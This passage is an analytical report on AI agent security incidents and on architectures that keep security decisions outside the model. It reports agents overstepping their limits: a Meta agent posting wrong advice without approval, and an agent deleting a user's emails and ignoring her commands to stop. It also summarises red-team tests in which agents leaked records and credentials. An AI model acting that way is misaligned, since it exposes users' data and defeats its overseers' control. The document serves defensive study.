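At Meta, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours other employees could see sensitive data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee followed the advice, not the engineer who had consulted the agent. Engadget's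 *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says it was the employee who had asked the question.

Meta classified the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". A source cited by Engadget said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or made the data public. The damage therefore seems to have been limited to the exposure. None of these accounts includes the agent's advice, so an outsider can't judge how hard the mistake was to spot.

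Clayton said that the agent took no action apart from posting an answer, although the word "rogue" in the headlines suggests that it opened the data to other employees. Its unauthorised post was a fault, but the data could be exposed only if someone followed the advice. The engineer who consulted the agent might have posted the same answer after reading it. The Verge points out, however, that a person might have tested the answer further before posting it, and that it is unclear whether the engineer meant to share it at all.

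Clayton also said that the incident would have been avoided had the engineer who acted on the advice "known better, or did other checks". A footer marked the post as automated, and Meta said the employee's reply showed they knew it came from a bot. The label did not prevent overreliance in this case, but one incident can't show how many other employees read the label and checked the advice.

Nobody had to approve the agent's post before it appeared, and the employee apparently did not test the advice before using it on systems that held sensitive data. Meta's controls also allowed one employee's change to expose those systems to colleagues. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified problems that contributed to the incident. These problems could matter more than the agent's answer, since a human colleague's forum post can also be wrong.

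### Agents with more access than their users

At Meta, the agent caused damage only through an employee's actions, but an agent with broad permissions can do harm directly. Most of the best-documented examples are tests by security researchers, which show that an attack is possible but not that a criminal has carried it out.

In 2025, researchers at Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, built a replica of a customer service agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for creating agents. The replica answered emails and could look up customer records. The researchers got it to send them customer records they were not entitled to see. Nothing outside the model checked whether the sender had a right to the records, and the agent could read every customer's record when it needed only the one the email was about. No real customer lost data, because the agent was a replica.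 A company that used the same design with other safeguards might have stopped the attack.

In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede tested two assistants that employees were using through Slack, a workplace chat program. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped programmers. Companies connect such assistants to systems like email, code storage and video meetings. Testers attacked the two assistants for a month, and Beede presented the results at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference.

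The agents acted through service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. These accounts had more permissions than many employees. If the surrounding software checks only what the service account may do, an employee who is not allowed to open a file can get the agent to open it. This makes the agent a confused deputy, even when the employee doesn't know that the file is off limits. The table lists Beede's findings and the check that appears to have been missing in each case.

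| What happened in the test | Missing check |
|---|---|
| Agents acted with the service account's permissions | Whether the person asking may take the action |
| In a conversation with several employees, an agent revealed other people's email and meeting data | Whether everyone in the conversation may see the data |
| An agent kept its access to GitHub, a site for storing code, after a user had disconnected it | Whether the user's permission is still valid |
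| An agent disclosed part of the credentials for a service account | A barrier that keeps credentials out of the model's reach |
| An agent posted a phishing message to a channel for all staff | Approval before a message goes to everyone |

A more suspicious model might have refused some of these requests, but it would not have fixed the GitHub connection, which should have ended when the user disconnected it, regardless of what the model wrote. The phishing message is worrying because employees who have learned to distrust emails from strangers may be less careful with a message from their company's own assistant. Beede's test shows that the agent could post the message, but it did not measure how many employees would have clicked on it.

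These results are stronger evidence than Zenity's replica that companies deploy agents with excessive permissions. They do not show that an outside criminal exploited the two assistants. We also can't use them to estimate what share of workplace agents have these faults, because they cover only two agents and conference organisers have little reason to feature a month of testing that finds nothing.

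Some agents have caused losses without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads safety work at Meta's AI division, described how an agent had deleted emails from her inbox, which she had connected to OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. According to The Decoder, the agent did this despite clear instructions not to and ignored her commands to stop. Her instructions were only text for the model to interpret, whereas a deterministic check would have blocked each deletion until she approved it.

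### Whether the incidents amount to a trend

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, asks whether incidents like these show a trend. In *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters*, Kayser-Bril (2026) concedes that such incidents could be cherry-picked from a much larger number of cases in which language models helped, and that people who blindly trust a chatbot might also have made a foolish mistake without it.

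Kayser-Bril still thinks AI is probably making matters worse, because language models can change people's beliefs and are therefore likely to strengthen automation bias. Someone who might have doubted a solution copied from an internet forum a few years ago may now trust a chatbot's answer. He calls this argument largely theoretical, and he had found no study of how language models affect the security habits of non-programmers.

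He also asked computer repair shops whether their customers had followed bad advice from a chatbot. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had not seen such a case. A specialist in Munich had seen several in which customers kept restarting a damaged hard drive on a chatbot's advice, which can make the damage worse. Even a survey of every repair shop in Germany would miss the people whose computers worked again after a chatbot's advice, because they don't take them to a repair shop.

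Ibrahim and colleagues tried to count cases of overreliance more systematically. They took 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, and had three language models label each one from its title and description. All three models labelled 147 incidents (11%) as overreliance, and only these were counted. After plotting the yearly number of these incidents and their share of all incidents from 2015 to 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the number has risen as AI has spread, and that overreliance has persisted as a share of the total.

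The count covers all kinds of AI, so it includes incidents that do not involve language models. The labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers read 100 of the incidents without knowing how the models had labelled them. Judging by the published scores, this researcher agreed with 26 of the 37 that the models had labelled as overreliance, and found 11 more among the other 63. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 100 of the 147 labels would be correct and the models would have missed about 200 other incidents, so the true total would be around 300, roughly twice the published one.

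This correction is rough because the sample is small and the paper is inconsistent about its makeup. According to the text, 50 of the 100 incidents were labelled overreliance, but the results table gives 37. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to describe trends but recommend further validation before making stronger claims.

The underlying entries can be thin too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) describes the Meta case from a single article, with qualifiers such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in another incident collection, has an AI-written summary that attributes the exposure to an agent that gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval". The summary omits the employee who followed the advice, so a model using it to label the incident might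 not label it as overreliance, although The Verge's account makes that fairly clear. Anyone combining the two collections would also have to notice that both entries describe the same incident.

News reports can disagree about whether AI caused an incident. In December 2025, an Amazon cloud computing service failed for 13 hours. Kayser-Bril attributes the failure to automated software that restarted the service regardless of the consequences. The Decoder writes that code changes by an AI agent contributed to the failure, while Engadget writes that the involvement of Amazon's AI coding tool was apparently coincidental.

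Even a perfect list of reported incidents would not give the risk of relying on a model, because it has no denominator. To calculate a rate, someone would have to know how often people relied on a model, including all the times when nothing went wrong. The number of reported incidents is roughly

reported incidents = occasions of reliance × P(harm on one occasion) × P(someone reports the harm).

The number of incidents added to the database each year can double even if each use of a model becomes half as risky. As a hypothetical example, suppose people rely on models 10 million times in one year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 1% of the harmful cases reach the news. The database then gains 10 incidents. The next year, people rely on models 40 million times, but only one use in 20,000 causes harm. If 1% of the harmful cases still reach the news, the database gains 20 incidents.

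The chance that someone reports the harm can also change. Moffatt's claim for a few hundred dollars attracted attention partly because a ruling about a chatbot was new, and the hundredth such ruling may not make the news. Journalists may look harder for AI failures when the public is worried about AI, but they can't report mistakes that nobody notices.

Dividing by each year's total number of AI incidents, as Ibrahim and colleagues do, does not solve the problem, because that share would fall if fraud with faked videos became more common, even if people relied on chatbots as much as before. Only operators could supply a useful denominator, since they know how many questions their chatbots answer and how many resets or refunds their agents approve. They would also need the random checks described earlier to find unreported mistakes.

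## The argument for keeping security decisions outside the model

Operators seldom know how often their models would make a harmful mistake, because incident reports and tests with cooperative customers don't measure that. Even so, they have to decide which actions a model may take. The following argument combines points that government agencies and researchers mostly make separately:

1. A language model receives its operator's instructions and untrusted text in one channel.
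2. No known training makes it separate the two reliably.
3. An attacker can choose what to write and can try again after a failure.
4. Some actions are hard to reverse.
5. Therefore, the right to perform those actions should not depend on the model's judgement.

The conclusion follows only if the operator also has something better to rely on than the model's judgement, such as a phone number the customer registered years ago. Most of the objections concern cases where the operator has nothing better, or where the alternative fails too.

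### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

This conclusion predates language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One is least privilege, which in a support system limits the tools the model has. Another is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*).

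Under complete mediation, checking a customer's identity at the start of a chat is not enough, because she may prove that she owns one account and then ask about another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical company that checks its support agent's permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using its old approvals to call account-management functions. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

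*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and Tymshare's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

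The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy proposed capabilities as the solution. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. Hardy left readers to show that lists of who may access what do not solve the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and such lists are fundamentally different.

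A support model is in the same position as the compiler in "The Confused Deputy" when it uses the operator's authority over every account to serve one user. A recovery code works somewhat like a capability, because it gives access to one account no matter how the user describes her request.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent whose tasks vary than to a support agent that only resets passwords and tracks parcels, because the support agent's operator can list the tools it needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to set the minimum privileges for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Their paper is a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written to collect comments, and sets no requirements. It focuses on agents used inside organisations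 and leaves public-facing ones for possible later work. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses.

### One channel for instructions and data

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, misleads developers into expecting a complete fix.

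SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field on a web page, such as a search box, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and mark everything the user types as data, so the database can't execute it.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received. If a recruiter asks a model to score a job application, the candidate can hide an instruction in the application to approve it. Developers can label the application as data and train the model to give such text less weight, but nothing in how the model works enforces the distinction between data and instructions. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

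This is a good reason to think developers cannot guarantee the separation, but it doesn't establish how often models will fail. A human recruiter also takes in her manager's instructions and a job application the same way, by reading them, yet she would seldom obey an instruction hidden in the application. Experiments are needed to find out how close training can bring a model to that standard.

For password resets, the argument applies even without prompt injection. An impostor can lie about who he is, as in the Instagram breach, and even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have no evidence of who was typing.

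### Whether training can solve the problem

David C calls reducing prompt injection a lively area of research, but thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate it. He recommends caution towards any product that claims to stop it. He also advises against relying on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

The public competition described earlier supports this view. Nearly all the models eventually broke most of their policies, though newer models may resist better.

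More recently, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has acknowledged that developers still have work to do on prompt injection, and it advises companies that deploy agents to use deterministic controls and least privilege. The admission is credible because it is unflattering to developers, although the advice also passes part of the responsibility to their customers. In August 2026 the NCSC issued interim advice after models took unsanctioned actions in several incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the agency warned operators not to rely solely on models' built-in safeguards. Formal guidance is still to come.

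All this is evidence that no reliable method is known, but one may still be possible. If developers found one, the case for keeping dangerous tools away from a model that reads strangers' emails would be much weaker, but the case for not letting it decide who owns an account would hardly change, because impostors could still lie to it.

### Choosing the words and trying again

Attackers can also try a deterministic check repeatedly, but its designers can calculate the odds of success. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for services that give access to US government systems, require recovery codes sent to a user to have at least six random digits. A guess at a six-digit code succeeds one time in a million, and ten guesses succeed about one time in 100,000. By the earlier calculation, if each attempt to deceive a model had a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts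 would succeed about 10% of the time.

The comparison overstates how secure the code is, since attackers rarely guess it. They trick the owner into reading it aloud or take over her phone number. But they have to do this separately for each owner, whereas wording that deceives a model once may work on thousands of accounts.

David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their approach, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. This helps only if the operator logs the failures and a person or program responds to them in time.

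### Actions that are hard to reverse

Unlike an error in a draft email, the disclosure of private messages to a stranger can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could persuade the agent that a deletion was routine and didn't need approval.

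In another of their scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change files throughout a company's computers. An insider asks it to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete them. The agencies recommend that a person approve any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. An approver might still click "yes" out of habit, but such requests should be rare enough to attract attention.

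The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That is stricter than the argument requires, since an agent could safely handle the conversation in a password reset if it could not affect who received the link. But they also recommend some measures that depend on models, including a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The guidance is the considered opinion of five countries' security agencies, but it includes no measurements of how much each control reduces harm.

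Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how the operator designs it. An immediate password reset can give a thief the account before its owner can react, but a delay with a warning lets the owner cancel the reset. NIST accepts that account recovery may involve long waits because people seldom need it. It also requires at least two notification addresses per account and a notification after every recovery, with instructions for owners who did not request the recovery.

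NIST's recovery methods show what an operator can rely on instead of a convincing story.

| Recovery method | Evidence that the person has to supply |
|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | A random code that the service issued earlier, which the owner keeps offline |
| Issued recovery code | A code that the service sends to one of the account's recovery addresses |
| Recovery contact | A code that the service sends to someone the owner chose in advance |
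| Repeated identity proofing | Proof of identity consistent with the original identity check |

In the first three methods, the owner sets up the evidence before losing access. Instagram's faulty tool instead accepted an address that the requester supplied during the conversation.

NIST also allows other methods, such as dealing with an agent of the service, if the operator bases them on a documented risk analysis. "Agent" here evidently means a representative, and NIST does not specify whether a language model could fill that role. For accounts whose owners have never proved their identity, NIST requires one of the codes or a recovery contact. Most social media accounts presumably fall into this group, though the guidelines do not bind private companies.

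### Ordinary code fails too

Moving a decision into code does not make the decision correct. Meta attributed the Instagram breach to a bug outside the model. David C's comparison with SQL injection also shows how slowly developers can adopt a fix. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

A bug in code can also be worse than a weakness in a model. An attacker who finds a reset function that doesn't compare addresses can use it successfully on every account, whereas a model that can be tricked may still refuse some of the attacker's requests.

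Programmers can test and repair code more conclusively than a model. A test that requests a link to an unregistered address would reveal the missing comparison before launch. Once the programmers add the comparison, the attack fails however the attacker words the request. If they instead train the model to refuse the request, they have to find out whether it also refuses the many other ways of phrasing it.

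This advantage shrinks as the rules become more complicated. The last time Hardy wrote down Tymshare's conditions for letting a program open a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Every new permission created security problems in previously safe programs, and every new restriction broke working ones. The compiler's code for writing output was correct when written, and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory.

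The same thing can happen when a company connects a model to an old reset function. Suppose programmers wrote the function for trained employees who verified callers before using it. Letting it accept any email address may have been acceptable then, but it is dangerous once a model calls it for anyone who opens the chat. A company needs to re-examine each function it gives a model, even if the code hasn't changed in years.

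### Human help desks make the same mistake

Another objection is that people are not obviously better than models at recognising impostors. Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in California in July 2025. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a hacker phoned the help desk Cognizant ran for it, pretended to be an employee and obtained new passwords without proving his identity. It also says the staff ignored its procedures for verifying callers, and puts the damage from the attack that followed at about $380 million. Cognizant has rejected the blame, saying Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help desk services, not to manage its cyber security.

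These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, a written rule failed because staff could reset a password without following it. An assistant with the same powers and the rule in its instructions could fail the same way, so the case supports applying the same restriction to employees, not giving the decision to a model. If the reset software requires a code from the registered phone, a caller can't get a reset just by persuading whoever answers.

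The comparison between staff and models matters more for unusual requests that software can't settle, which operators often pass to staff. Employees can phone the caller's manager or ask a colleague, and an attacker can't question them thousands of times an hour. But employees can also be tired, rushed or eager to help. None of the research cited here tested the same impostors on both a human help desk and a current model, so it is unknown which would give away more accounts.

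Human review looks more useful as an addition to a technical barrier than as a replacement for one. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, summarises an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which human review helped to limit the damage. It adds that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. A very capable agent might indeed find a way around a barrier that its designers thought secure. But the incident was one test case, and most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved the planted dangerous command.

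### Owners who cannot pass the check

Fixed rules lock out some legitimate account owners. IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost her password, authentication devices and backup codes loses the account for good. IDPro compares this with more forgiving systems and concludes that any of these approaches may be right, depending on the attacks a service expects.

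A model could help some honest customers who fail a security check, and the benefit might look large at first. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 honest customers and 10 impostors fail a shop's normal check each month. A model that examines their stories approves 95% of the honest customers and 20% of the impostors, so it returns 950 accounts to their owners and gives 2 to thieves. Letting the model decide would be worthwhile unless one theft did more harm than 475 lockouts.

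Attackers will make more than ten attempts a month once they hear that one in five works. If 5,000 impostors try the following month, the model gives away 1,000 accounts while still returning 950 to their owners. A trial with few attackers would therefore have misled the shop. This assumes the model's error rates stay the same and nobody intervenes, but even a much better model could have the same problem if stolen accounts were valuable enough.

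Operators can reduce lockouts without relaxing the check. NIST recommends encouraging people to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that losing a phone does not lock them out. Services that send recovery codes have to let owners register at least two recovery addresses. Backups help only people who set them up in advance, and many won't. For everyone else, a photo-sharing service may find it acceptable to use a slow recovery process that sends a warning to every known address. A bank might reasonably insist on seeing the customer in person.

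### Letting a model refuse but not grant

Models may detect fraud that a fixed rule misses, because a programmer doesn't have to anticipate each sign of it. For example, a requester might have the right code but be unable to name anything he has ever bought from the shop, or he might tell the same unusual story as three other people that morning.

An operator can use this ability without letting the model override the check. The reset goes ahead only if the requester passes the check and the model does not object:

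P(impostor succeeds) = P(passes the check) × P(model does not object | passes the check).

The last factor can't exceed 1, so the model can only lower an impostor's chance of success, as long as the operator doesn't weaken the check because the model is there. Suppose 1% of impostors pass the check, perhaps because they have taken over the owner's phone number, and the model blocks 40% of those. Only 0.6% of impostors then succeed. If the model could also grant resets by itself and approved 20% of impostors, about 20.8% would succeed, assuming its mistakes were independent of the check's.

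Under the stricter arrangement, an attacker who fools the model only removes its objection and still has to pass the check. Liu and Gao's experiments with code reviewers also lend some support to treating a model's yes and no differently, because false assurances misled the models more than false alarms did. But those models were receiving notes, not judging customers. None of the studies in this report measures how many impostors a support model would catch.

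Refusing honest requests also creates work for staff. If the model refused 3% of 10,000 honest requests, staff would have 300 extra cases to review. They might approve nearly all of them without looking, which would make the model's warnings useless. The operator should also limit what the model can do when it objects to a request. If it can freeze accounts, a stranger could use it to lock out someone he dislikes. Allowing it to stop only the current request prevents this.

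Even so, wrongly refusing a request usually does less harm than wrongly approving one. NIST similarly reasons that failing to cancel a lost or stolen authenticator, such as a phone or security key, usually has worse consequences than cancelling one in error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want agents to stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. A model may therefore ask for more human approval than the designers require, but it should not be able to waive approval they do require.

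### Which decisions the argument covers

The argument is strongest when a wrong approval is hard to undo and the operator has evidence outside the requester's influence. The table applies these two conditions to common decisions.

| Decision | Where the argument places it |
|---|---|
| Sending a password reset link or changing a registered address | A check in code, based on evidence arranged before the request |
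| Showing a customer's records | A check in code on every access |
| Deleting logs or critical records | A person, under a rule that the model can't waive |
| Granting a small refund | The model, within limits that code enforces |
| Refusing a request or passing it to staff | The model, in addition to the fixed checks |
| Judging whether an email is phishing | The model or an analyst, with limits on what the verdict can trigger |
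| Explaining a policy or drafting a reply | The model, because the argument is about permissions |

David C suggests testing a refund system by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, since that is the worst prompt injection could do. If a tool allows one $20 refund per account, an attacker with 1,000 accounts could take $20,000. A shop that can afford that loss may let the model decide. Otherwise, it should also cap the daily total.

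David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A visitor who has not logged in can't choose where an ordinary reset email goes, so a model processing that visitor's text shouldn't be able to either.

The argument applies only partly to phishing detection. Its premises hold, because the attacker writes the email, can send many versions of it and may do lasting damage if one gets through. But no simple check in code can determine whether an unusual invoice is genuine, and an analyst may not be more accurate than the model. The operator can still prevent a verdict of "safe" from authorising anything else, so that an employee who accepts it still needs the usual second approval before paying an invoice to a new bank account.

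Keeping security decisions outside the model also does not protect a customer who buys a ticket because a chatbot misstated the refund rules. The chatbot needs no special permission to give a wrong answer, so this can still happen at a company with perfect checks on its reset function.

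## Designs that keep the decision outside the model, and how they perform

Operators can keep a decision outside the model by removing one field from a function or by rebuilding the whole agent around two models. For example, a redesigned version of the online shop's account-recovery assistant explains how recovery works, asks which account the user has lost and passes the request on. It can't choose where the reset link goes, because ordinary code takes the address from the account record.

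An impostor gains nothing by persuading this assistant. The remaining risks are in the code, the owner's mailbox and the exceptions the shop makes for people who can't use either.

### Tools that run with the user's permissions

In the simplest design, the model has no permissions of its own. When a logged-in customer asks about an order, the software around the model runs the lookup with her permissions and takes her customer number from the login, not from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests two versions for a furniture retailer's chatbot. The customer can enter her credentials when the model is about to act, or the system can block access to other customers' data for the whole session. The model may still misunderstand her request, but it can't act on another customer's order.

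This works only if the operator establishes the user's identity outside the conversation. If the model fills in the customer number from the chat, the lookup runs for whoever the user claims to be.

A user in an account-recovery chat has not logged in, so the model's tools should run with a visitor's permissions. The user can request a reset link sent to the registered email address, as on an ordinary "forgot password" page, but can't view the account or change that address.

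An attacker can misuse a customer's access even when permissions are set correctly. The attacker might trick her into pasting text that makes the chatbot look up her data and leak it through a link. She is allowed to see the data, so the permission check passes. To prevent such leaks, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) recommends that assistants show links only to approved sites.

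### Checks in code before an action

Some rules, such as a cap on refunds or a waiting period after a change of address, depend on more than the user's identity. A deterministic check can enforce them by testing each of the model's requests before the tool runs and blocking any that break a rule.

The check must also cover the exact request the tool carries out. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which the model proposes an action and trusted software adds the caller's authenticated identity and session. A policy engine then approves or rejects the complete request. Only a separate program, the executor, can carry it out. The executor first checks that the request matches the approval and that the approval is recent and unused. If an agent gets approval to email an invoice to a manager and then changes the recipient, the executor rejects the request.

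SecureClaw also withholds private values from the model, which receives a reference number and a short summary instead. The recovery assistant could work the same way. It could write "I've sent a link to the address on file" without receiving the address, so an impostor couldn't get it to reveal the address.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o mini as the model, 31.5% of 629 attacks succeeded without a defence, and 0.64%, or about four, succeeded with SecureClaw. The agent completed 61% of ordinary tasks with SecureClaw, down from 70% without it. This is a large gain in security for a moderate loss in task completion, but the attacks were not adapted to the defence, and GPT-4o mini is a small, old model.

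A faulty check leaves the recovery assistant open to attack, as happened at Instagram. A reset function with no address field avoids that fault because there is no supplied address to check. The code that looks up the registered address can still have a bug, and an attacker can bypass the protection if another function lets him change that address first. Ma and Schmid likewise assume in their guarantees that every sensitive action passes through the executor. They also warn that a rule can be too coarse and permit an action on the wrong person's account.

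### Confirmation through a contact on file

Before an unusual change, the shop can ask the owner to confirm it through a phone number or email address she registered earlier. The assistant may start the process and explain what to do. Ordinary software generates the confirmation code, sends it and checks the reply. Ideally, the owner enters the code in a separate form so that the model never handles it.

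The contact must predate the request, unlike the one in the Instagram video. A shop should also be wary of a contact that changed recently, such as the day before, and warn the previous contact before relying on the new one.

An intruder who controls the account holder's mailbox can defeat this design if the code or link is sent there. The intruder asks for a reset, opens the link and deletes the message. Every component works as intended, so neither a better model nor a bug-free check would help.

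Requiring confirmation by both email and phone makes it harder for an attacker to take over an account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers control the mailbox for 0.5% of accounts and the phone for 0.2%. If the two were independent, attackers would control both for 0.001% of accounts. In practice the figure would be higher, because many people read email on their phones and a thief with an unlocked phone has both. The second contact also locks out more owners. If 3% of honest requesters have lost access to their mailbox and 5% to their phone, about 8% can't supply both, compared with 3% who fail an email check alone.

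Attackers also trick account owners into reading codes aloud, so the message should name the action the code authorises. "This code lets someone reset your password" gives the owner more information than six digits alone.

### Human approval

In one design, software holds the model's request until a person approves it. A person can judge cases that no rule anticipated, but Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. That prediction fits the later finding that most of Anthropic's testers approved a planted dangerous command.

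Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that user approval offers much protection by itself. They point out that most users understand little of computer commands. An email is fairly easy to review on a desktop screen but harder to review through a voice assistant. Even an attentive reviewer may miss data hidden in a message, because the screen may not show all of it.

With a personal assistant, the person who approves an action is usually the one the action would harm. In account recovery, the person in the chat may be the attacker, so their approval doesn't protect the account owner. A shop needs approval from an employee or from the owner, reached through contact details already on file.

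The employee should see evidence the requester couldn't have written, such as when the registered address last changed and whether the owner replied to a warning. Keeping the number of cases small also helps. If 10,000 people ask for a reset each month and automatic checks settle 98% of the requests, employees have 200 to examine. At 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours. Giving the same attention to all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, and if a shop won't pay for that time, its employees will click through the requests without examining them carefully.

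### Willison's two-model pattern

A recovery assistant needs only a few fixed functions. An assistant that reads a customer's emails and acts on them is harder to restrict, because it needs many tools and any email may contain an attacker's instructions.

Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

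Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email and store it under a label such as VAR1, then a command to have VAR1 summarized. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and displays it on the privileged model's command. Because the privileged model handles only the labels, an instruction in the email might spoil the summary but can't make the privileged model delete the user's messages.

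The quarantined model may return an answer directly if software can verify that the answer belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice". Willison called his proposal "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection.

The pattern also assumes that the user's words can be trusted. That is reasonable when someone is managing her own inbox but wrong in a recovery chat, where an impostor's false claim would go directly to the privileged model.

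### Six patterns for restricted agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, including the two-model pattern. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits the tasks an agent can do.

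| Pattern | What the model does | What an attacker's text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and does not see the results | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the request |
| Plan then execute | Fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Uses a separate, isolated model for each document and accepts only restricted answers | The answer about that document |
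| Dual LLM | Plans with labels while a quarantined model reads the text | The values behind the labels |
| Code then execute | Writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Turns the request into a query, then loses access to the user's words before writing the reply | The query |

The redesigned recovery assistant is closest to an action selector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service chatbot whose possible actions include referring the user to the settings panel to change a password. The model makes no security decision there, and the panel applies its own checks. However, the assistant can't help with requests its designers did not foresee.

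Context minimisation is meant to stop users from manipulating the reply. If a customer asks for a car quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount, the system first turns the request into a database query. The model that writes the reply then receives the query and the listed price, but not the customer's instructions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns by reasoning about ten example applications. This reasoning shows what each design rules out, but experiments are needed to measure how much useful work each design still allows.

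### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known code-then-execute system. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

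1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. The interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and tags it as untrusted because it came from the email.
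4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If Bob's address is already on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter asks her.

If an attacker writes "forward all messages to me" in the email, the instruction has no effect because the program contains no forwarding step. A subtler attack makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the original two-model pattern would then send the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL catches the substitution at the last step because the address is not on the trusted list.

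CaMeL calls its tags capabilities. They record where a value came from and who may read it, whereas the capabilities Hardy proposed gave their holder access.

If the shop ran its recovery chat on CaMeL and treated the user's words as trusted, an impostor could ask for a reset link to be sent to his own address. The privileged model would write a program to send it, and the interpreter would run that program. The shop could prevent this with a policy that accepts only addresses from the account record, but a reset function without an address field would also prevent it and is much simpler.

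### Security, completed tasks and costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own system, Randori. Like CaMeL, Randori tracks where data came from, but its plan can declare in advance that specific untrusted data may be used for a sensitive action. They ran 16 tasks three times each without attacks, and also combined each task with nine attacks.

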